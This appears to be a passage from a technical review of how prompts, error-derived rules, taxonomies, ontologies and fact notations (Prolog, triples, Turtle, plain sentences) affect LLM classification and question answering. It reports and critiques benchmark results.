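Gupta and colleagues did not test a prompt that says only that two categories are often confused. An exploratory experiment with classroom photographs comes closer. Two researchers took five categories that CLIP, a small model that matches images with words, classified poorly, and identified the category that CLIP most often chose instead of each one. They then gave two larger models hints about these pairs, using 20 photographs per category.

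One kind of hint only stated that the image might show one category of the pair and not the other. Another described how the two look different. The table gives average accuracy over the five categories.

| Hint | Qwen3.5-27B | Qwen3.6-27B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 37% | 40% |
| Names the pair | 57% | 42% |
| Describes the difference | 64% | 63% |

Accuracy in some categories changed sharply, which the averages don't show. For photographs of someone standing near a blackboard, naming the pair reduced Qwen3.6's accuracy from 35% to 5%, while describing the difference raised it to 65%. The effects were reversed for Qwen3.5 on the category "stand", where naming the pair raised accuracy from 25% to 70% and describing the difference lowered it to 20%.

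The researchers also tested whether other guidance would have worked as well. They tried a general warning that categories can look similar, and a description of CLIP's second most frequent confusion instead of its most frequent. The original description was clearly better than the general warning in four of ten comparisons, and clearly better than the description of the other pair in three of eight. All of these cases involved the two categories that CLIP found hardest, "blackboard" and "answer". For those two, it seemed to matter which pair the description covered.

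The experiment can only suggest ideas for a proper test. The researchers adopted the descriptions after seeing how the first hints performed on the same photographs, and they did not correct for the number of comparisons. With 20 photographs, one answer changes the result by 5 points.

Another problem is that each photograph received the hint written for its true category, which included that category's name. A model could improve by guessing a category mentioned in the prompt, and a system labelling new photographs would not know which hint to use. The descriptions of the other pair also named the true category, so such guessing can't explain the whole effect. But the experiment doesn't show whether the same hints would cause errors on photographs of the rival category.

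### Differences that a rule can express

Some confusions are easier to put into a rule than others. *From Errors to Rules* (Cui, Xue and colleagues, 2026) tested a method called ERGO on eight classification tasks with Claude Sonnet 4.5. ERGO classifies 20 training texts at a time, shows the model its correct and incorrect answers, and has it rewrite the prompt with rules for the categories it confused. It keeps whichever of the resulting prompts performs best on separate validation texts.

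Rules worked well where the labels followed a hidden convention. TREC is a collection of questions sorted by the type of answer they require, and it counts companies and other organisations as "human beings". After one mistake about a Japanese electronics company, the model wrote a rule that corrected more than 25 test questions. ERGO reached 90.0% on TREC, compared with 89.3% for a prompt with 20 varied examples. Accuracy fell by 5.5 points when the model could revise only the examples in the prompt and not the rules.

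A single rule can also distinguish many pairs of categories. In CLINC150, a collection of requests to a digital assistant, several confusions arise because one category is for creating or changing something and the other is for asking about it. Setting a reminder and checking a reminder are one example, and calendar entries have a similar pair. The model formulated the general rule after one error. A list of confusion relations would need a separate entry for each pair and would still not state the rule.

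Where errors were scattered over many unrelated pairs of categories, examples did better than rules. On 20 Newsgroups, a collection of forum posts, ERGO scored 66.8% and the varied examples 70.8%. Over all eight tasks, both averaged 85.6%. Cui and colleagues then tried six more collections to see whether the pattern of errors predicts where rules will help. ERGO did not come first on any of them, including the three where errors were concentrated in a few pairs. Scattered errors were therefore a fairly good sign that rules would not help, but rules did not always help where errors were concentrated.

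Sometimes the confusion comes from how the categories are defined. Of the 737 errors that remained on Flipkart with partners and rules, 114 were between *Car Interior & Exterior* and *Car Interior*, which appear in different branches of the catalogue but cover the same products, so no clue in a listing can separate them. *Fusion Wear* is a milder case, because it combines Western and Indian styles by definition. The full method reduced the number of *Western Wear* listings that the model put in *Fusion Wear* from 112 to 71. In the fallacy data, appeals to anger and appeals to emotion overlap similarly. Before writing a rule for a frequent confusion, it is worth checking whether the two categories should be merged.

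### Reusing rules with another model

If written rules capture facts about the categories, they should also help models that did not write them. A company could then use a large model to write the rules once and run a cheaper model with them from day to day.

Gupta and colleagues tested this in two ways on Flipkart. In the version with model-specific knowledge, they found which categories each smaller model confused and had the much larger Qwen3-235B write rules for those categories. In the version with fixed knowledge, they used the categories that Qwen3-235B itself confused and gave every model the same partners and rules. The scores are macro F1.

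| Knowledge supplied | Ministral 3B | Ministral 8B | GPT-OSS-20B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (retrieval only) | 59.0 | 63.9 | 64.8 | 66.7 |
| Fixed | 67.1 | 71.5 | 75.2 | 73.3 |
| Model-specific | 72.8 | 74.4 | 73.0 | 74.7 |

The fixed set of pairs improved every model by roughly 7 to 10 points, and three of the four did even better when the pairs came from their own errors. Which categories are confused depends partly on the categories and partly on the model, so a confusion relation should be checked again when the model changes.

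Most of this benefit probably came from the partners. For the smallest models (two to four billion parameters), model-specific partners alone raised the average score from 59.9 to 67.2, and adding the rules raised it to 71.4. Larger models did not necessarily write better rules. Qwen3-32B scored 76.7 with its own rules, two points more than with rules written by Qwen3-235B.

Cui and colleagues found that prompts written by Claude Sonnet 4.5 raised the average accuracy of the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 from 74.1% to 82.9%, while prompts written by Haiku itself raised it to 82.4%. Nearly all of the gain came from two collections, TREC and the hate-speech collection Ethos, where Haiku had started at around 50%. Average accuracy fell slightly on the other six.

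Other studies of optimized prompts, which can contain much besides rules, have had mixed results. In *Benchmarking Prompt Optimization of Large Language Models With Chess* (2026), moving a prompt from one model to another improved results on chess puzzles in 31 of 49 combinations and worsened them in 16. In *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026), prompts transferred between models lowered accuracy by an average of 1.4% on a difficult test of whether one sentence follows from another. A prompt can correct tendencies particular to one model, and there is little reason to expect those corrections to help a model with different tendencies.

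The receiving model must also be able to apply what it reads. *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (2026) measured how well models of different sizes carried out rules that the researchers had planted, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A model with one billion parameters scored 0.51, one with eight billion scored 0.73, and those with 14 billion or more scored about 0.80. In a related test, using the same family of models to write and read the instructions made no clear difference.

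### Faulty rules, faulty labels and the cost of long prompts

Gupta and colleagues checked a random sample of 50 Flipkart rules. Each of the three researchers judged every rule and rejected any that were incorrect, misleading, incomplete or unhelpful. On average they accepted 87.3%. They were judging the output of their own method, so an independent expert might be stricter. Even at this rate, a prompt with about 28 rules, the average for Flipkart, would contain three or four that a reviewer would reject.

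The method also depends on labelled training texts, and some labels may be wrong. To test the effect of wrong labels, the researchers replaced a share of the Flipkart labels with random ones. They compared the results with those of ModernBERT and RoBERTa, two much smaller networks that they trained on the same labels.

| Training labels | ModernBERT | RoBERTa | Partners and rules |
|---|---|---|---|
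| All, unchanged | 80.0 | 81.7 | 76.7 |
| 20% replaced | 60.0 | 61.0 | 72.1 |
| 50% replaced | 41.8 | 40.9 | 70.1 |
| Only a tenth of the texts | 23.2 | 31.8 | 70.2 |

With a fifth of the labels replaced, the full method lost its advantage over retrieving 20 categories, a much simpler procedure that uses no training labels and scored 72.3. The partners and rules may look very robust here partly because a language model can classify many listings without any training labels.

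Random errors are also easier to withstand than consistent ones, because they scatter over 350 other categories and seldom make any one pair look frequently confused. If annotators had consistently mixed up the same two categories, their mistake would have entered the rules directly.

With clean and plentiful labels, the small trained networks were more accurate. RoBERTa led by 5.0 points on Flipkart, 22.7 on Web of Science and 19.2 on LEDGAR. On Flipkart, it matched the partners and rules with half of the training data, or about 18 texts per category. Changes to the test texts, such as spelling mistakes and shortened titles, lowered its accuracy by 9 points on average, compared with 5 for the partners and rules.

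Partners and rules also make every prompt longer. On Flipkart, the average input grew from 1,344 to 7,139 tokens (the words and word fragments that a model processes), and the typical delay grew from 0.43 to 0.88 seconds. On Web of Science, with about 54 rules per prompt, the input grew to 10,144 tokens and the delay to 1.24 seconds. Writing the rules took a one-time 3 to 16 million tokens per collection.

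Including rarer confusions improved the scores further. When the researchers raised the share of errors covered from 75% to 90%, macro F1 increased on all three collections, but the prompts became about 1.5 to 1.8 times as long, so they kept the 75% threshold.

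## Do hierarchies and ontologies help a model choose a category?

Partners and distinguishing rules come from a model's errors, so someone first has to label texts and run a classifier on them. But a taxonomy, such as an online shop's departments and subdepartments, usually exists already.

A program can show the model every category with its full path in the taxonomy, such as *pet supplies > dogs > houses*, and have it choose among them all at once. It can also have the model choose level by level, first the department and then a subdivision of that department. Or it can retrieve the branches that most resemble the text and show only those. Full paths give the model more information about each category, while the other two methods shorten the list it chooses from.

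### How errors build up from level to level

Choosing by level replaces one hard choice with several easier ones, but all of them have to be right. With three levels,

accuracy = *a*₁ × *a*₂ × *a*₃,

where each *a* is the accuracy at that level for texts on which the model has made no mistake so far. If the values are 0.9, 0.6 and 0.6, the result is 0.324. Of 100 texts, 90 are in the right place after the first choice, 54 after the second and only 32 after the third. For half of the texts to end up in the right category, three equally accurate choices would each have to be right about 79% of the time.

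In this example, 46 texts are already in the wrong branch when the model makes its last choice, so the list contains no correct category for them. The model can recover only if it goes back or if the list also includes categories from other branches. If it recovered on a third of these texts, overall accuracy would rise from 32% to about 48%. Allowing a model to go back is not enough by itself, since the fallacy models could do so and still scored only about 25% with the three-tier hierarchy.

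### Leaf names, full paths and steps

Yoshimura and Kashima (2025), in *Hierarchical Text Classification Using Black Box Large Language Models*, compared three prompts for GPT-4o mini. One listed only the leaves, the narrowest categories in the tree. Another listed the full path to every leaf. The third had the model choose one level at a time, without going back to an earlier choice.

They used 1,800 test texts from each of two collections. Their version of Web of Science has 7 fields and 136 narrower topics. The Amazon product reviews have 6 departments, 62 subdivisions and 309 leaf categories. The table gives the average input length and the accuracy at each level when the prompt contained no labelled examples. With leaf names, the researchers looked up the higher levels from the leaf the model chose.

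| Collection and prompt | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Input tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web of Science, leaf names | 67.7% | 39.3% | – | 833 |
| Web of Science, full paths | 62.7% | 40.1% | – | 1,249 |
| Web of Science, level by level | 61.6% | 40.5% | – | 784 |
| Amazon, leaf names | 63.7% | 35.7% | 25.7% | 1,337 |
| Amazon, full paths | 81.7% | 59.1% | 49.1% | 3,354 |
| Amazon, level by level | 84.7% | 57.6% | 43.6% | 511 |

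On Web of Science, the taxonomy made no real difference to the final result. The three scores lie within 1.2 points of each other, and the standard error of a difference is about 1.6. Choosing the field first had two effects that cancelled out. The model placed fewer papers in the right field than when it picked a specific topic and the program looked up the field. But once it had the right field, it chose the topic correctly 65.2% of the time, compared with 58.1% for leaf names.

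On Amazon, the model was nearly twice as accurate with full paths as with leaf names alone, most likely because many Amazon leaf names mean little without their path. For example, the leaves *houses* and *doors* are for dogs, and *swings* is for babies. With leaf names alone, the model put 36% of the reviews in the wrong department, and full paths halved that share. Web of Science topics such as *Alzheimer's Disease* or *computer-aided design* are clear without a path. In *HierPrompt*, Zhang, Su and colleagues also attribute the weak results of earlier methods to ambiguous and imprecise category names.

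Yoshimura and Kashima attribute the advantage of full paths to the depth of the hierarchy and the large number of candidates. But their two collections differ in both depth and the clarity of the names, so the experiment can't separate the effects of the two. Depth alone wouldn't make a path informative if the leaf name already described the category fully.

Choosing level by level gave the best accuracy for Amazon departments, where the model had only six options. It fell behind at the deeper levels, as expected when the accuracies of successive levels multiply (0.847 × 0.680 × 0.754 ≈ 0.43). Full paths showed the model what each department contained before it chose one.

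### What the accuracy costs

Without examples, the stepwise prompts for Amazon omitted most of the tree, so they used less than a sixth of the input tokens that full paths needed. Labelled examples removed this advantage because the program repeated them at every step. With 20 examples, the stepwise prompts used 6,473 input tokens on Amazon, compared with 5,575 for full paths. On Web of Science, where each example is a whole abstract, they used 11,755, compared with 6,822.

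Full paths and examples both take up space in the prompt, and examples are the better use of that space when the names are already clear. On Web of Science, leaf names with one example reached 42.7%, while full paths without examples reached 40.1% and made the prompt longer. On Amazon, full paths did better. Leaf names with 20 examples took 3,425 tokens and reached 39.2%, while full paths without examples took slightly fewer tokens and reached 49.1%.

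The researchers also trained HPT, a smaller network designed for hierarchies, on 1,250 labelled texts from each collection. On Web of Science, it scored 57.1% on the narrow topics, compared with 44.0% for the best prompt. On Amazon, it scored 37.7% at the third level, compared with 53.2% for a prompt with full paths and 20 examples. Yoshimura and Kashima write that HPT generally did better on Amazon too, but their results table shows the opposite. The training set had about nine texts per topic on Web of Science and four per leaf on Amazon, so the comparison reflects the effect of scarce labels as much as that of hierarchies.

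### Structure or wording?

The full path of *houses* gives its position in the tree and also supplies the words "pet supplies" and "dogs". Golde, Jedema and colleagues (2026) tested position and words separately in *Hierarchical Text Classification with LLM-Refined Taxonomies*. They gave some classifiers codes such as 1.10.20, which show where a category is in the tree but not what it means.

Their classifier was DistilBERT, a small network that turns texts and labels into lists of numbers and compares them. The researchers trained it on between 33,000 and 59,000 texts from each collection. As a baseline, they trained a version that did not take labels as input and just had a separate output for each category. The table gives macro F1.

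| Labels | Amazon | Books | Web of Science | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14.2 | 34.8 | 72.0 | 40.3 |
| Position codes | 35.1 | 50.8 | 76.7 | 54.2 |
| Leaf names | 45.7 | 58.3 | 78.5 | 60.8 |
| Full paths | 43.2 | 58.2 | 78.3 | 59.9 |

Codes without meaning raised the average by almost 14 points, so structure seems to help by itself. However, the baseline also differed in that it did not compare texts with labels. A test with shuffled codes, which would no longer match the tree, could show how much of the gain came from structure.

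Leaf names scored higher than the codes on every collection, although they contain no explicit information about the tree. Adding the rest of the path lowered the scores slightly. On Amazon, it lowered this classifier's score by 2.5 points, whereas it had raised GPT-4o mini's by more than 23.

Training probably explains the difference. DistilBERT was trained on thousands of labelled Amazon reviews, from which it could learn that *houses* contains reviews about dogs, whereas GPT-4o mini had only the prompt. The few-shot results fit this explanation, because the advantage of full paths over leaf names on Amazon shrank from 23 points without examples to 14 points with 20. The DistilBERT result is therefore not a reason to leave paths out of a prompt.

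Golde and colleagues mainly studied whether a language model could improve the taxonomy itself. They gave Claude models the whole tree and had them rename, merge, move or insert categories. With leaf names as labels, the new taxonomies raised average macro F1 from 60.8 to between 62.1 and 62.5. Better wording probably accounts for much of this gain, because moving a category to another branch doesn't change its leaf name. But merging and inserting categories also changes what the classifier has to predict, and the researchers did not test each kind of change separately.

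They also measured how easily the parent-child links could be recovered from the numbers DistilBERT uses to represent the categories. The refined taxonomies did worse on this measure than the human ones, even though they led to better classification. So a hierarchy that a network can easily reproduce is not necessarily the most useful one for sorting texts. The researchers did not check whether a librarian or a shop manager would accept the new categories, which matters if people have to use them too.

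### Retrieving part of the taxonomy

Zang, Zgrzendek and colleagues (2025), in *KG-HTC*, combined paths, levels and retrieval in one method. It needs no labelled texts and works as follows:

1. A separate network compares the text with the name of every category and retrieves the closest ones at each level. For Amazon, these are 10 subdivisions and 40 leaves.
2. The program keeps a link between two retrieved categories if one is the parent of the other. It writes the resulting paths into the prompt.
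3. The model chooses a department from the full list of departments.
4. At each lower level, the model chooses among the children of its previous choice and the categories retrieved for that level, whichever branch they belong to.

The last step addresses accumulating errors. If the model wrongly chooses *baby products* for a review of a dog door, *doors* can still appear on the final list because retrieval found it independently.

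The paths can also show which meaning of a category name applies. In an example from Zang and colleagues, the Amazon taxonomy places *cleansers* under *bath body*. This path shows that the cleansers are for people, so a review of washing-up liquid belongs in *dishwashing* instead.

The table shows macro F1 at the deepest level for GPT-3.5 Turbo. DBpedia, a collection based on Wikipedia, has 219 categories at its third level. For the bottom two rows, the researchers used samples of 5,000 texts and compared retrieved branches with the whole taxonomy.

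| Condition | Web of Science | DBpedia | Amazon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone, all texts | 35.8 | 67.2 | 12.9 |
| KG-HTC, all texts | 63.0 | 89.4 | 44.5 |
| Whole taxonomy in the prompt, sample | 61.6 | 88.4 | 43.1 |
| KG-HTC, sample | 65.1 | 90.2 | 46.2 |

Showing the model only the retrieved branches of the taxonomy gave a very large improvement over the unaided model, but showing it the whole taxonomy gave most of the same improvement. At the deepest level, the retrieved branches did better than the whole taxonomy by 1.8 to 3.5 points. At the top level, the whole taxonomy did better on all three collections, by 1.3 to 2.7 points, perhaps because a model choosing a department benefits from seeing everything the departments contain.

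It is harder to tell how much the paths themselves contributed, because KG-HTC also shortened the list of options at each lower level, and the researchers did not test the same short lists without paths. They also replaced any answer that wasn't a category with a random category. This may have widened the gap further, since a model choosing among 510 leaves without help may have given more invalid answers.

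Retrieval was a weak point on Amazon. When the model got the third level wrong, the right leaf was among the 40 retrieved ones only 39% of the time. On Web of Science, the right topic was among the 20 retrieved ones for 73% of the errors, so the model more often chose the wrong topic when the right one was on the list. Gupta and colleagues found the same difficulty on that collection. Zang and colleagues tested the effect of list length only on DBpedia, where scores stayed nearly the same with anything from 20 to 50 retrieved categories.

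An open-weight Qwen2.5 model also improved, for example from 23.0 to 34.3 on Amazon's leaf categories, though its score on Amazon departments fell from 78.3 to 76.2. All these models are small or old by the standards of late 2026. A current model can handle a list of several hundred categories more easily, so shortening the list would help it less. It still couldn't tell from the name alone that the category *houses* means houses for dogs.

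### What an ontology adds

An ontology can contain many kinds of relation, and Guo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Ontology-Enhanced Knowledge Graph Completion using Large Language Models*, measured what some of them contribute. Their system, OL-KGC, does not sort texts. It receives a triple and judges whether it is true, with the help of several kinds of statement:

- Classes, domains and ranges. The domain of a relation is the class its subject must belong to, and the range is the class its object must belong to. Both are *person* for "has wife".
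- Compositions, in which two relations in sequence imply another. If Morgan Stark's father is Iron Man and Iron Man's wife is Pepper Potts, then Pepper Potts is Morgan's mother.
- Equivalence and disjointness. If "ally of" and "friend of" are equivalent, either implies the other. If "friend of" and "enemy of" are disjoint, they can't both hold between the same two people.

A language model drafted these statements for each knowledge graph, and human experts checked them. The check is necessary because a plausible rule can be false, as the composition rule in the example is for anyone with a stepmother.

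For each triple, a program selects the relevant statements and turns them into sentences, such as one saying that Iron Man belongs to the class *person*. The model receives these sentences, the triple, and a list of numbers that represents how the two things and their relation fit into the graph.

For example, without the statements, the model accepted the triple (Los Angeles, located in, Country), presumably because the words are closely associated. The range of "located in" requires a particular country, such as America, rather than the concept of a country. When the input included this constraint, the model rejected the triple.

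Guo and colleagues removed parts of the input on FB15K-237, a graph with 237 relations drawn from the public database Freebase. They report the losses as ranges across several measures, in percentages of the full system's scores.

| Removed from the input | Relative loss |
|---|---|
| All ontological statements | 15.8–20.1% |
| Classes and the constraints based on them | 9.5–12.0% |
| Equivalence, disjointness and similar constraints | 4.6–6.3% |
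| Numbers representing the graph's structure | 7.1–8.5% |

They also removed the compositions, but plotted the resulting loss without giving a number. The losses are somewhat smaller in percentage points than the table suggests. Without the ontology, precision (the share of accepted triples that are true) fell 14.9 points, from 76.3% to 61.4%.

Classes probably mattered most because they apply to every triple. The ontology for this graph has 16,073 statements about classes, 2,597 about equivalence, disjointness and the like, and only 93 compositions. The ranking therefore reflects how many statements of each kind were available, and a single composition might still be very useful where it applies. WN18RR, a graph of word meanings, has only 11 relations, which left little for the ontology to describe, and OL-KGC's accuracy there was just 0.6 points above that of the best competing system.

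The drop in performance without the ontology may also overstate the ontology's value. KoPA, an earlier system that feeds similar numbers to a trained language model but uses no ontology, had a precision of 70.8% on FB15K-237. OL-KGC without its ontology did much worse than KoPA. If the researchers removed the ontology's statements from a model that had learned to rely on them, part of the drop came from disrupting the model.

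Guo and colleagues fine-tuned OL-KGC's model on triples accompanied by these statements. The experiment therefore does not show how much the same statements would help in the prompt of an unmodified model.

### Which relations carry over to prompts

Prompting experiments directly support only the link between a category and its parent, and mainly where category names are ambiguous. This link is also easy for a model to use. If *houses* belongs to *dogs* and *dogs* belongs to *pet supplies*, then *houses* belongs to *pet supplies*. A full path already contains that conclusion, so the model doesn't have to derive it.

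Domains and ranges correspond, in classification, to the conditions a text must meet before a category can apply, like the yes/no questions in the fallacy experiment. Such conditions are worth trying because OL-KGC performed much worse without classes, but the questions alone helped only one of the three models in the fallacy experiment.

Stating that categories are disjoint adds little when the model may choose only one, because that instruction already excludes the others. It could matter more when a text can have several labels. A program can handle equivalence better outside the prompt, by merging the two categories or accepting either name. Compositions seem least likely to help, because the model has to find two facts and combine them correctly to benefit. Where possible, a program can derive the conclusion in advance and put it in the prompt as a plain fact.

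## Does it matter whether relations are written in Prolog, as triples or in plain sentences?

For models from 2025 and 2026, the choice between Prolog, triples and plain sentences for facts in a prompt seems to matter less than whether the names are readable words. But the evidence is indirect, because most comparisons of notations also changed the names or the content.

### The same relations in four notations

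These three lines of Prolog state a confusion, a membership and a rule:

```prolog
often_mistaken_for(contextomy, accent).
belongs_to(accent, ambiguity).
informal(X) :- belongs_to(X, ambiguity).
```

As triples, they become:

```
(contextomy, often mistaken for, accent)
(accent, belongs to, ambiguity)
(ambiguity, belongs to, informal fallacies)
```

Turtle is a standard notation for ontologies:

```
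:contextomy  :oftenMistakenFor  :accent .
:accent      rdfs:subClassOf    :ambiguity .
:ambiguity   rdfs:subClassOf    :informalFallacy .
```

In English, the lines could read: "Models often mistake contextomy for the accent fallacy. The accent fallacy is a fallacy of ambiguity. All fallacies of ambiguity are informal."

In all four versions, the order of the names shows that contextomy is the right category and accent is the wrong answer. English grammar makes this clear, but the formal versions depend on a well-chosen relation name. A reader of `confusion(contextomy, accent)` would have to guess which is which. A Prolog relation can also take more than two arguments, so `often_mistaken_for(contextomy, accent, gpt_4o)` could record which model makes the mistake. A triple relates only two things, so recording the model would take extra triples about the confusion itself.

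The versions also differ in how clearly they show what a statement covers. The Prolog rule covers anything that belongs to ambiguity. In English, "All fallacies of ambiguity are not formal" could mean that none of them is formal or only that some are not. The triples leave open whether the accent fallacy is informal, because nothing establishes that "belongs to" carries over from one level to the next. The Turtle version settles this because the standard defines `rdfs:subClassOf` to carry over.

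These examples are about equally long, but a complete Turtle file also needs opening lines that define prefixes such as `rdfs:`. N-Triples, a related notation, spells out the full web address of every name each time. Canedo (2026), in *The Answer Path and the Grounding Instruction in LLM Question Answering*, found that sets of 50 facts took an average of 644 tokens as short phrases and 2,383 in N-Triples, or about 13 and 48 tokens per fact.

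### Triples and text in 2024

In 2024, triples seemed to have a clear advantage over plain sentences. *Large Language Models Can Better Understand Knowledge Graphs Than We Thought* (Dai, Hua and colleagues, 2024) tested five models on Wikipedia articles and biomedical abstracts from which people had extracted triples. The models received either the document or its triples in random order, and answered questions that required one, two or three facts. They did better with the triples in all 30 comparisons. On one-fact questions about Wikipedia articles, GPT-4 answered 59.2% correctly from the documents and 75.5% from the triples.

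But the researchers had generated the questions from the triples, so the list contained every fact the model needed and left out the rest of the document. The result shows that extracted facts are easier to use than a whole document, but not that triples are easier to read than sentences.

Their other experiment came closer to testing notation. For questions about Wikidata, they supplied the same part of the graph as shuffled triples, as sentences built by fixed rules, or as fluent text written by another model. Shuffled triples generally did best, but the models tested, ChatGPT and two versions of Vicuna, are long outdated. In one case from *Enhancing Large Language Models with Reliable Knowledge Graphs* (2025), however, GPT-3.5 answered a question correctly from sentences but struggled with triples.

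### Seven notations with newer models

Canedo put 125 questions about Wikidata to six models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each prompt contained about 50 triples in one of seven notations. The score, from 0 to 1, measures how closely the words of the answer match those of the correct one.

Five notations, including Turtle, N-Triples and short phrases, scored almost the same, between 0.580 and 0.589. The other two, JSON-LD and RDF/XML, scored 0.503 and 0.495. Canedo points to the relation names, which JSON-LD and RDF/XML gave only as Wikidata codes, such as P166 for "award received". On questions that needed one fact, scores varied by 0.234 across all seven notations but by only 0.021 among the five that Canedo lists as having readable relation names. Length doesn't explain the gap, because N-Triples was the longest notation and still did well.

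This explanation is plausible but not certain. The printed sample of Turtle, the notation with the highest score, appears to use codes for the relations too, with readable names only for the things they connect. If the sample is representative, the nested markup of JSON-LD and RDF/XML may be part of the cause. Canedo notes that separating the two causes would require testing the low-scoring notations with readable names and the high-scoring ones with codes, but did not run that test.

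On questions that needed three facts, the notations differed by only 0.036. But these harder questions came from another collection. The supplied triples contained the full answer to just 16 of its 43 questions, so a better notation could not have helped a model find the full answer to the rest.

The experiment also provides little evidence about fluent sentences, because its "prose" version has lines such as "Sungkyunkwan University country South Korea", which is a triple without the brackets.

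### Order and noise

Dai and colleagues also tried sorting the triples by relevance to the question. On LC-QuAD 2.0, a large set of questions about Wikidata, this raised Vicuna 7B's score from 32.8% to 35.7% but made almost no difference to ChatGPT's. Printing a relevance score next to each triple helped ChatGPT slightly but lowered Vicuna 7B's score to 26.1%. Canedo found no effect of order with the newer models, whose scores differed by 0.006 between prompts that kept the triples needed for the answer together and prompts that scattered them.

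Dai and colleagues tested the effect of noise by deleting a growing share of the things in the graph, or replacing them with unrelated ones. The table shows accuracy on LC-QuAD 2.0.

| Model | Intact graph | 90% deleted | 90% replaced | Loss from replacement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 50.6% | 19.2% | 17.6% | 33.0 points |
| Vicuna 13B | 43.0% | 18.5% | 17.5% | 25.5 points |
| Vicuna 7B | 32.8% | 13.2% | 12.0% | 20.9 points |

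Noisy or incomplete graphs lowered ChatGPT's score by 65%, Vicuna 13B's by 59% and Vicuna 7B's by 64%, relative to their starting scores, which shows no clear effect of model size. The researchers concluded that larger models are more sensitive to such graphs, but ChatGPT, which lost the most points, also started with the highest score.

They also concluded that false facts do more harm than missing ones, but on this collection, replacing correct facts with false ones lowered scores by only 1 to 1.5 points more than deleting them. Most of the damage therefore came from losing the correct facts, which happens in both cases.

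Canedo's noise test kept the necessary facts. When unrelated triples replaced all the other triples, the average score of four newer models changed by only 0.003. The two studies are compatible, since a model may perform well despite surplus facts and still fail when the facts it needs are missing or wrong.

### Sentences and triples with the same content

*OMNIA* (Ieng, Sahri and colleagues, 2026) compares triples with sentences made from them. Its system proposes new triples for a knowledge graph and has Mistral 7B, a small open-weight model, judge whether each one is true. The table gives F1 scores for four graphs. In the last two columns, the prompt also contained similar triples from the graph, written in the same form as the triple being judged.

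| Graph | Sentence alone | Triple alone | Sentences with context | Triples with context |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FB15K-237 (general facts) | 0.68 | 0.75 | 0.85 | 0.86 |
| CoDEx-M (facts from Wikidata) | 0.68 | 0.62 | 0.91 | 0.84 |
| WN18RR (word meanings) | 0.63 | 0.74 | 0.72 | 0.87 |
| Socio-Economic (policy documents) | 0.59 | 0.58 | 0.68 | 0.58 |

With context, sentences did better than triples on CoDEx-M and the socio-economic graph, worse on WN18RR, and about the same on FB15K-237. The context usually made a larger difference than the notation.

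Half of the test triples were true, so a model that accepted everything would have a precision of 0.5, a recall of 1 and an F1 of 0.67. Most of the scores without context are close to 0.67, as is the best score for the socio-economic graph. The notations differ most clearly on CoDEx-M and WN18RR with context.

WN18RR has unusual names, as in the triple (theophrastaceae.n.01, member meronym, pistacia.n.01), which falsely places the pistachio in the plant family Theophrastaceae. Mistral rejected the triple but accepted the sentence "A member of the Theophrastaceae is a pistachio tree". The researchers attribute this to the unusual names, which they say make the sentences harder to interpret. Another possibility is that Mistral accepted the sentence because it sounds like an ordinary botanical fact.

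A language model that turns triples into sentences can change their meaning. When simply told to write each triple as a sentence, one model changed the meaning of 8% of 500 triples, for example by rewording a false statement so that it looked valid. All 500 sentences were correct when the model was explicitly told to keep the content unchanged. A fixed template such as "X belongs to Y" avoids the problem but produces some clumsy sentences.

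### A full ontology or a short verbal list

For an ontology, the choice is often between a complete formal file and a short summary. *Extracting Ontology-Compliant Knowledge from Scientific Text Describing Irradiated Materials* (Sbodio, Martínez Galindo and colleagues, 2026) tested both with six open-weight models. The models extracted facts from passages about materials for fusion reactors as a knowledge graph that had to follow the ontology.

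One version of the prompt contained the ontology in Turtle. The verbal version listed only the names of the classes and the relations each class can have. A third version used BAML, a compact language for defining types of data. All the prompts included worked examples. The table gives the average share of 111 passages for which the extracted graph was close enough to the correct one. Under the strict standard, correcting the extracted graph could take at most 10% as much work as deleting it and building the correct one from scratch. The lenient standard allowed 20%.

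| Instructions | Ontology | Strict | Lenient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | Turtle | 25.5% | 42.0% |
| Simple | Verbal list | 23.0% | 39.3% |
| Simple | BAML | 30.2% | 49.6% |
| Detailed | Turtle | 30.9% | 49.1% |
| Detailed | Verbal list | 28.1% | 46.8% |

Turtle's lead over the verbal list was only two to three points, or about three passages. Even this small lead may not come from the notation, because the verbal list also contained less knowledge. It left out constraints such as the class a relation's object must belong to. The worked examples showed graphs in Turtle in both versions and could have supplied some of what was missing. Sbodio and colleagues considered the verbal list unsuitable for prompts without examples and did not test it in them.

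BAML kept most of the constraints, but the models also had to answer in a different format, JSON. Under the strict standard, BAML's lead over Turtle with simple instructions came almost entirely from one model, gpt-oss-20b, which scored 9.0% with Turtle and 34.2% with BAML. Without that model, the averages would be 28.8% for Turtle and 29.3% for BAML. Detailed instructions helped gpt-oss-20b almost as much as switching to BAML did, raising its Turtle score to 27.9%.

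### Why names matter

Replacing the name `cat` with `p1` throughout a Prolog program changes nothing in the query results except the name. A language model also draws on what it has learned about the word. *From Reasoning to Learning*, a 2025 survey, illustrates this with the statement "Sam is a dragon", from which an English reader may infer that Sam is dangerous and a Chinese reader that Sam brings good fortune. In formal logic, neither conclusion follows unless a rule about dragons supplies it.

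For classification, this extra knowledge usually helps. A model can connect a text about kittens with the category `cat`, but it can't connect it with `p1` unless the prompt explains the code. The same associations can mislead. A category called `accent` suggests pronunciation, so `accent_fallacy` is a safer name, ideally with a definition.

Meaning can also interfere with logic. People tend to accept an argument when they find its conclusion believable, whether or not it follows, which psychologists call a content effect. *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility* (2025) recounts that Lampinen and colleagues found this effect in language models in 2024. It appeared both in syllogisms (short arguments with two premises) and in the Wason selection task, a puzzle about which cards to turn over to test a rule.

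Poddar, Sahoo and Ghosh (2025), in *Understanding Syllogistic Reasoning in LLMs from Formal and Natural Language Perspectives*, tested 14 newer models on 40 syllogisms they wrote with ordinary words, on versions with invented words such as "blargs" and "zimons", and on versions with the premises in the opposite order. The table shows how often five of the models were right, and how often they gave the same answer when invented words replaced the ordinary ones.

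| Model | Correct | Same answer with invented words |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 99.6% | 99.2% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 99.5% | 97.1% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 95.8% | 92.1% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 69.8% | 81.0% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 59.2% | 92.1% |

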